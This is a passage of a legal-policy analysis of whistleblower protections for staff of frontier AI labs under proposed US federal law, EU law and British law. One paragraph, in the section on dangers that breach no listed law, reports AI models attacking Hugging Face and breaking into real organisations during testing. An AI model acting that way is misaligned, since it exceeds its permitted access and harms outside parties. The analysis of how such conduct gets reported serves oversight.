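Another amendment would add breaches of state AI laws to what the bill counts as an AI violation. As written, the bill would not cover a breach of SB 53 unless the conduct also broke federal law or involved a substantial and specific danger. Staff in California can already report such breaches under state law, so the amendment would matter most to a lab's employees in states without a similar law.

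Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation. A lab with $50 billion in revenue could face a $500 million fine for one dismissal. That would deter retaliation far better than California's $10,000 penalty, but it might also push labs into settling weak claims. A smaller change would help whistleblowers on visas, for whom double back pay is of limited use if they have to leave the country. It would treat an employer's withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation and let whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years while their complaints continued.

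### Secrets, security and vague terms

The trade groups that called California's rules too unclear could object more strongly to the federal bill, which covers more people and has no threshold for deaths or damage. The bill's definition of AI includes any "set of techniques" meant to approximate a cognitive task, which could describe much ordinary software.

Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades without requiring a catastrophe. This answers the complaint about how serious a danger must be, but not the complaint about "appropriately respond", which is vague for both employers and employees.

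The trade secret objection is stronger. Federal trade secret immunity covers a whistleblower only if she reports in confidence, but the bill has no such requirement. Under the bill, she could send details of a training method to any member of Congress, and the Constitution protects members from being sued over what they reveal in debate. Gantt thinks the bill safeguards employers' legitimate interests, and its list of permitted recipients does exclude rivals and the press.

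As a further safeguard, the bill protects only a "lawful act". A lab could argue that a report containing trade secrets was unlawful and therefore unprotected. This would be a serious risk for someone reporting a danger that breaks no law, because the existing immunity covers only suspected violations of law. Congress could address both sides' concerns by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects, provided it is made in confidence.

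The same two words limit the risk to national security, since giving classified information to someone not cleared to receive it is ordinarily a crime. The bill does not, however, set up a secure reporting route for staff on classified contracts. A description of an unrepaired security flaw could also help a thief if it leaked from a congressional office. But a lab that leaves its best model open to foreign theft also endangers national security, and officials can't act on a flaw that nobody reports to them.

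### The bill's progress

Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, still listed the May 2025 referral as the latest action.

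That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress regards the defence bill as must-pass. Lawmakers were still seeking changes to the bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

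In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent before Congress went into recess, Legal 500 reported. One senator can block such a request. Rand Paul had blocked a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models this way on 16 September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Legal 500 does not name anyone who objected to Grassley's bill, but it described the bill as still pending on 5 November, so his attempt had failed.

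If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to introduce it again. The Democrats' new majorities may not hurt the bill's chances, since half of its original Senate sponsors were Democrats.

### Federal plans to override state law

S. 1792 would leave state whistleblower laws in force, but other federal proposals might not. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would override for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that labour groups and AI safety advocates criticised this provision.

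Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft has since become eleven separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In September, Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a House vote in December.

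General whistleblower laws, such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740, would probably survive such an override because they regulate how employers treat staff, not how AI models are built. SB 53's whistleblower rules are more likely to be overridden because they belong to a frontier safety law. A lab could argue that Congress had replaced the whole law, while an employee could argue that a ban on retaliation does not govern a model's development. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence that preserves state whistleblower protections.

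A federal override could also weaken section 1102.5 without changing its text. The section's protection for reporting a skipped safety test, for example, usually depends on a duty in SB 53. If Congress cancelled that duty without replacing it, an employee might no longer have a violation to report. Section 1102.5 would still protect her if Congress created a similar federal duty, because it also covers breaches of federal law.

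The Great American AI Act draft also included whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who found them less complete than those in Grassley's bill. Passing S. 1792 alongside the FRONTIER Act would let employees and paid contractors in every state report breaches of the new federal duties.

Senators have discussed a separate measure that would stop states from enforcing laws on certain AI risks, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters report. One of the negotiators, Amy Klobuchar, also sponsored Grassley's bill. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

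If passed as written, S. 1792 would protect the researcher, the team lead and the self-employed contractor when they report a substantial and specific danger to a manager, a regulator or Congress, even if the lab has broken no law. The contractor would gain the most because he has so little protection now. The bill would not protect any of them for telling a journalist or an outside safety organisation.

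## European and British law, which protect managers and some disclosures to the press

Unlike the American bill, whistleblower law in the European Union and the United Kingdom covers supervisors and managers and protects some people who go to a journalist. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there and in the EU, so many people who work on frontier models can use these laws.

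### Who the EU protects, and for reporting what

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, gave member states until December 2021 to have national laws protecting people who report breaches of EU law. It covers listed areas such as product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and network security. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of that Act.

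The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed people, directors, shareholders, volunteers, contractors' staff, former employees and job applicants. A team lead therefore has the same rights whether or not he directs his colleagues' work. The protection also covers relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation over the report, and "facilitators", who help the whistleblower in confidence. If the researcher asks a colleague to check her figures before she reports, the lab may not punish the colleague either.

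A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. She can report a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to hide one. She can also report conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but would "defeat the object or the purpose" of it. Retaliation includes threats, bad references, industry blacklists and the early termination of a contract for services, which is the most likely way for a lab to punish a self-employed tester.

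The AI Act imposes several duties on AI labs whose breach staff could report. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties also apply to American companies that sell in the EU. But a lab has until August 2027 to comply for any model it put on the EU market before August 2025, so the model's release date affects whether an employee has a breach to report.

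### When the protection began

Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that July and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows no change to Article 87 or its starting date.

The duties on general-purpose models had begun a year earlier, so in the meantime employees who reported their lab for breaking the AI Act had no assured protection. In a passage quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, the European Commission warned that there was "no legal protection against retaliation" for people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report such a breach. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the Directive already applied, because the AI Act is a product safety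 law. That argument now matters mainly to people who reported before August 2026, since someone who reports today can include earlier breaches.

A dismissed employee sues her employer under her own country's statute, so she could still lack the new protection if that country is slow to put it into effect. Some member states may be, according to the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu.

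### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a lab can send documents and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the matter is its responsibility. It also promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

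AIWI, which had some input into the tool's policies, says that three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying information. AIWI could not check whether this happens in practice. The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the tool's use. The Directive requires member states to compile yearly statistics, but only on reports to national authorities.

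An employee can easily pick the wrong form because the AI Office also runs a general complaints tool. That tool requires a name and does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A researcher who used it to report a skipped evaluation would identify herself and might still have to file another report elsewhere.

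A more serious risk is that the whistleblower tool accepts reports that the law doesn't protect. The AI Office invites information about activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", even if they don't violate the AI Act. Someone who reports a dangerous but lawful activity can count on the tool's confidentiality, but the Directive may not protect her from dismissal if the lab works out who she is.

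### A team lead in Paris goes to a journalist

Suppose the team lead works in his lab's Paris office. The lab has started selling a new model in Europe, and he has an email in which a director cancels a biological risk evaluation that the AI Act required. He reports this to the AI Office, which confirms receipt but then does nothing for three months. He then gives the email to a journalist, the newspaper publishes the story, and the lab fires him.

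Article 15 of the Directive protects a person who makes a public disclosure after reporting to the authorities, whether or not they also reported internally, if the authorities took no appropriate action within the time limit. The lead seems to meet this condition. His position would be weaker if the AI Office had told him it needed six months, or if it had started asking the lab for documents, which the lab could argue was appropriate action.

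Article 6 of the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies, such as the AI Office, the same protection as those who report to national authorities. This answers another objection the lab might raise, that the Directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one. A cautious lead could remove any doubt by also sending his report to a French authority.

He could have gone straight to the journalist if he reasonably believed that the breach might pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. He could also have done so if he reasonably believed that the authorities would probably not deal with the breach effectively, or that reporting to them would expose him to retaliation. A lab's failure to act on an internal complaint wouldn't by itself protect a disclosure to the press, because the lead would normally have to report to a regulator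 before going to the press.

Article 21 then protects him from being sued as well as from being fired. He is not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy if he had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection covers claims for defamation, copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets. But the American immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to the press. He needed the email to show that the lab had cancelled the evaluation, but he could not have justified handing over the model's training code in the same way. Article 21 also does not excuse a crime committed to obtain the information, such as breaking into the director's account.

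An employee who challenges his dismissal under the EU Whistleblower Directive has to show that he made a disclosure and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the lab was retaliating, and the lab must prove that it had justified grounds for dismissing him. Under Article 24, neither his confidentiality agreement nor an arbitration clause signed before the dispute can take away these rights. The ban on waivers protects only disclosures that meet the Directive's conditions, so a non-disparagement clause might still stop him from writing that the lab's leaders are reckless if he reveals no breach.

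### Dangers that breach no listed law

The Directive's main weakness for AI staff is that it protects only reports about breaches of EU law. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing "in real world conditions". Yet an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face while under test, and three Anthropic models broke into real organisations during security evaluations.

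The AI Office has asked both companies for information about these incidents, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. The companies could rely on the exclusion for testing. The Commission could answer that agents attacking outside computers are no longer in a laboratory. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run.

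This disagreement may help a whistleblower. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe her information falls within the Directive's scope, so if experts and the AI Office think the Act may apply, she has a good argument for protection even if a court later decides it does not. Her argument would be much weaker if she warned about a general direction of research, such as models whose reasoning is hard to monitor.

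Member states may protect more people than the Directive requires, and France does. Its 2016 law on transparency and corruption, strengthened in 2022, also protects people who report a threat or harm to the public interest. The law could protect the lead in Paris for reporting a dangerous model even if the lab had met every duty in the AI Act, though the same lead might have no claim in another member state.

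Human rights law also protects some disclosures to the press, but the outcome of a case is harder to predict. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements, and the courts fined him €1,000. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that this violated his freedom of expression. Nobody had shown that the arrangements were illegal, but the Court found that the public's interest in them outweighed the harm to PwC. A lab employee dismissed for speaking to the press could ask a national court to weigh the public's interest against the harm to the lab in the same way.

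### Danger as a ground in British law

The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. Its whistleblower protection comes from Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament added in 1998. A worker may report information if she reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or danger to anyone's health or safety.

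The ground of danger does not require a breach of law or a minimum number of deaths, and the employee need not work in safety. Suppose the researcher works in London, and her lab releases the chatbot from the earlier example, whose users sometimes stop taking their medication. She can report this even if the release was lawful. The affected users can all be in the United States, because the danger need not arise in Britain.

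The law gives less protection to warnings about unlikely catastrophes. The danger must already exist or be "likely", and in *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a suspected future breach of law, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that a future model will help someone make a biological weapon might fail that test. Her case would be stronger if the model were already on sale, because she could argue that it is endangering people now, even if any particular attack is unlikely to succeed. She must also disclose facts, such as test results, not just an opinion that the lab is careless.

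"Worker" covers many more people than "employee" does in American labour law. In *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that the term included a partner in a law firm who had reported suspected bribery at an associated firm in Tanzania. If a co-owner of a business can qualify, a team lead or research director plainly can. A contractor qualifies if he has to do the work himself and the lab is not in reality a customer of a business he runs. Many people supplied by an agency also qualify. A tester who runs his own firm and sells evaluations to several labs probably does not.

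### Whom British staff can tell

The easiest disclosure to protect is one to the employer. If a lab authorises a procedure for staff to report concerns to someone outside the lab, section 43C treats a report made that way as one to the employer. This could matter a great deal for evaluators who work inside labs. If a lab had a written policy that its London staff should take safety concerns to Apollo Research, a researcher who did so would be in the same legal position as if she had told her manager. California's whistleblower laws contain no such rule.

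A worker can also report to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator the government has listed for a particular subject. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's remit and that her information is substantially true. As of 2025, the list named nobody responsible for the safety of frontier AI. The Information Commissioner deals with personal data and Ofcom with online safety. The Health and Safety Executive and local councils can take reports of dangers to the public from work activities, but it is doubtful that this covers a chatbot's effect on its users. Members of Parliament are also listed, but only for subjects that another listed body already covers.

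The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, was not on the list. A researcher who took her results to the institute would therefore have to meet the same stricter legal conditions as one who took them to a newspaper. A tribunal would probably find the institute a more reasonable choice, but she could not be sure of that beforehand. The government could close this gap without a new Act of Parliament by adding the institute to the list.

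### The press under sections 43G and 43H

Section 43G protects disclosures to anyone else, including journalists, if the worker meets four conditions:

- She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true.
- She is not acting for personal gain, so she cannot sell the story.
- She has already told her employer or a prescribed person much the same thing, or reasonably believes that the employer would punish her for doing so. If no prescribed person covers the subject, it is also enough that she reasonably expects the employer to hide or destroy evidence.
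- The disclosure is reasonable in all the circumstances.

If the researcher in London told her manager about the chatbot and nothing changed for two months, she could meet the third condition without going to a regulator. British law is more generous than the Directive in that respect, but the fourth condition makes it less predictable. A tribunal would consider whom she told, how serious the danger was, whether it was continuing and how the lab had responded. It would also ask whether she had breached a duty of confidentiality the lab owed to others, so she should leave out anything that identifies users.

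Section 43H removes the need for an earlier report when the problem is "exceptionally serious". A model on sale that gives working instructions for making a nerve agent would surely qualify. The disclosure must still be reasonable, and a tribunal might ask why the employee went to a newspaper instead of the police, since publicity could lead someone to use the flaw before the lab had fixed it.

Section 43J voids any part of an agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure. Neither the researcher's confidentiality agreement nor a non-disparagement clause in her exit papers could stop her from making the disclosure about the chatbot. The protection continues after she leaves. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal allowed a former employee to claim that a bank had punished her, after she left, for a disclosure she made while working there. A lab that cancelled a former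 employee's vested equity because of such a disclosure could face a similar claim.

British law has no general immunity like Article 21 of the Directive. Section 43J defeats a contract claim, but the researcher would have to answer other secrecy claims by arguing that the disclosure was in the public interest. A dismissed employee also has a harder case than under the Directive, because the disclosure must be the main reason for the dismissal and a tribunal does not presume that it was. If she wins, her compensation is uncapped, which could matter to someone who has lost unvested shares. She has three months to bring a claim, which Parliament has voted to extend to six, but only seven days after the dismissal to ask for an interim order that keeps her contract or pay in place.

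### Google DeepMind's staff in London

No reported tribunal decision appears to have applied these rules to a warning about a frontier model, but DeepMind staff have organised over how Google uses their work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's decision to drop a promise not to develop AI for weapons, and to its sale of AI services to the Israeli military.

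British law protects employees from dismissal for joining a union or taking part in its activities at an appropriate time, usually outside working hours. It has no equivalent of the American exclusion of supervisors, so a team lead may join the same union as the people whose work he assigns. But even with a union's support, a statement about military contracts is protected whistleblowing only if it discloses facts that tend to show a crime, a danger or one of the law's other grounds, and goes to a suitable recipient.

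### Staff of American labs, at home and abroad

An employee who ordinarily works in Britain can rely on the 1996 Act even if her contract with an American lab names Californian law. Staff based in the EU can likewise use the law of the country where they work. They may need these local protections because American courts have been reluctant to apply American ones abroad. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the Dodd-Frank ban on retaliation did not cover a man in Taiwan who worked for a Chinese subsidiary of Siemens. Employees elsewhere in Europe may have much less protection. Several AI companies employ researchers in Zurich, but Switzerland is outside both the British and EU systems, and its parliament rejected a whistleblower bill for private employers in 2020.

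A researcher in California does not gain European rights just because her lab sells its models in Europe. According to AIWI, she may use the AI Office's tool, and might do so for its confidentiality and its staff's expertise, but she would not have the EU's protection from retaliation. Californian law would not protect her for that report either, because Section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, not of the AI Act, and SB 53 does not list a foreign regulator among its channels. If the same facts suggest that the lab has misled investors, she can report separately to the SEC. Otherwise she should stay anonymous or also report through a Californian channel, where she would be protected if the state's laws cover the danger.

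In the EU, a researcher, a team lead and a self-employed contractor can all report a breach of the AI Act. They can also go to the press if a regulator fails to act or an emergency leaves no time. In Britain, the researcher and the team lead can also report a danger that breaks no law, and can tell a journalist about it under stricter conditions. The contractor can do so only if he counts as a worker. None of them has these rights if they work in the United States.
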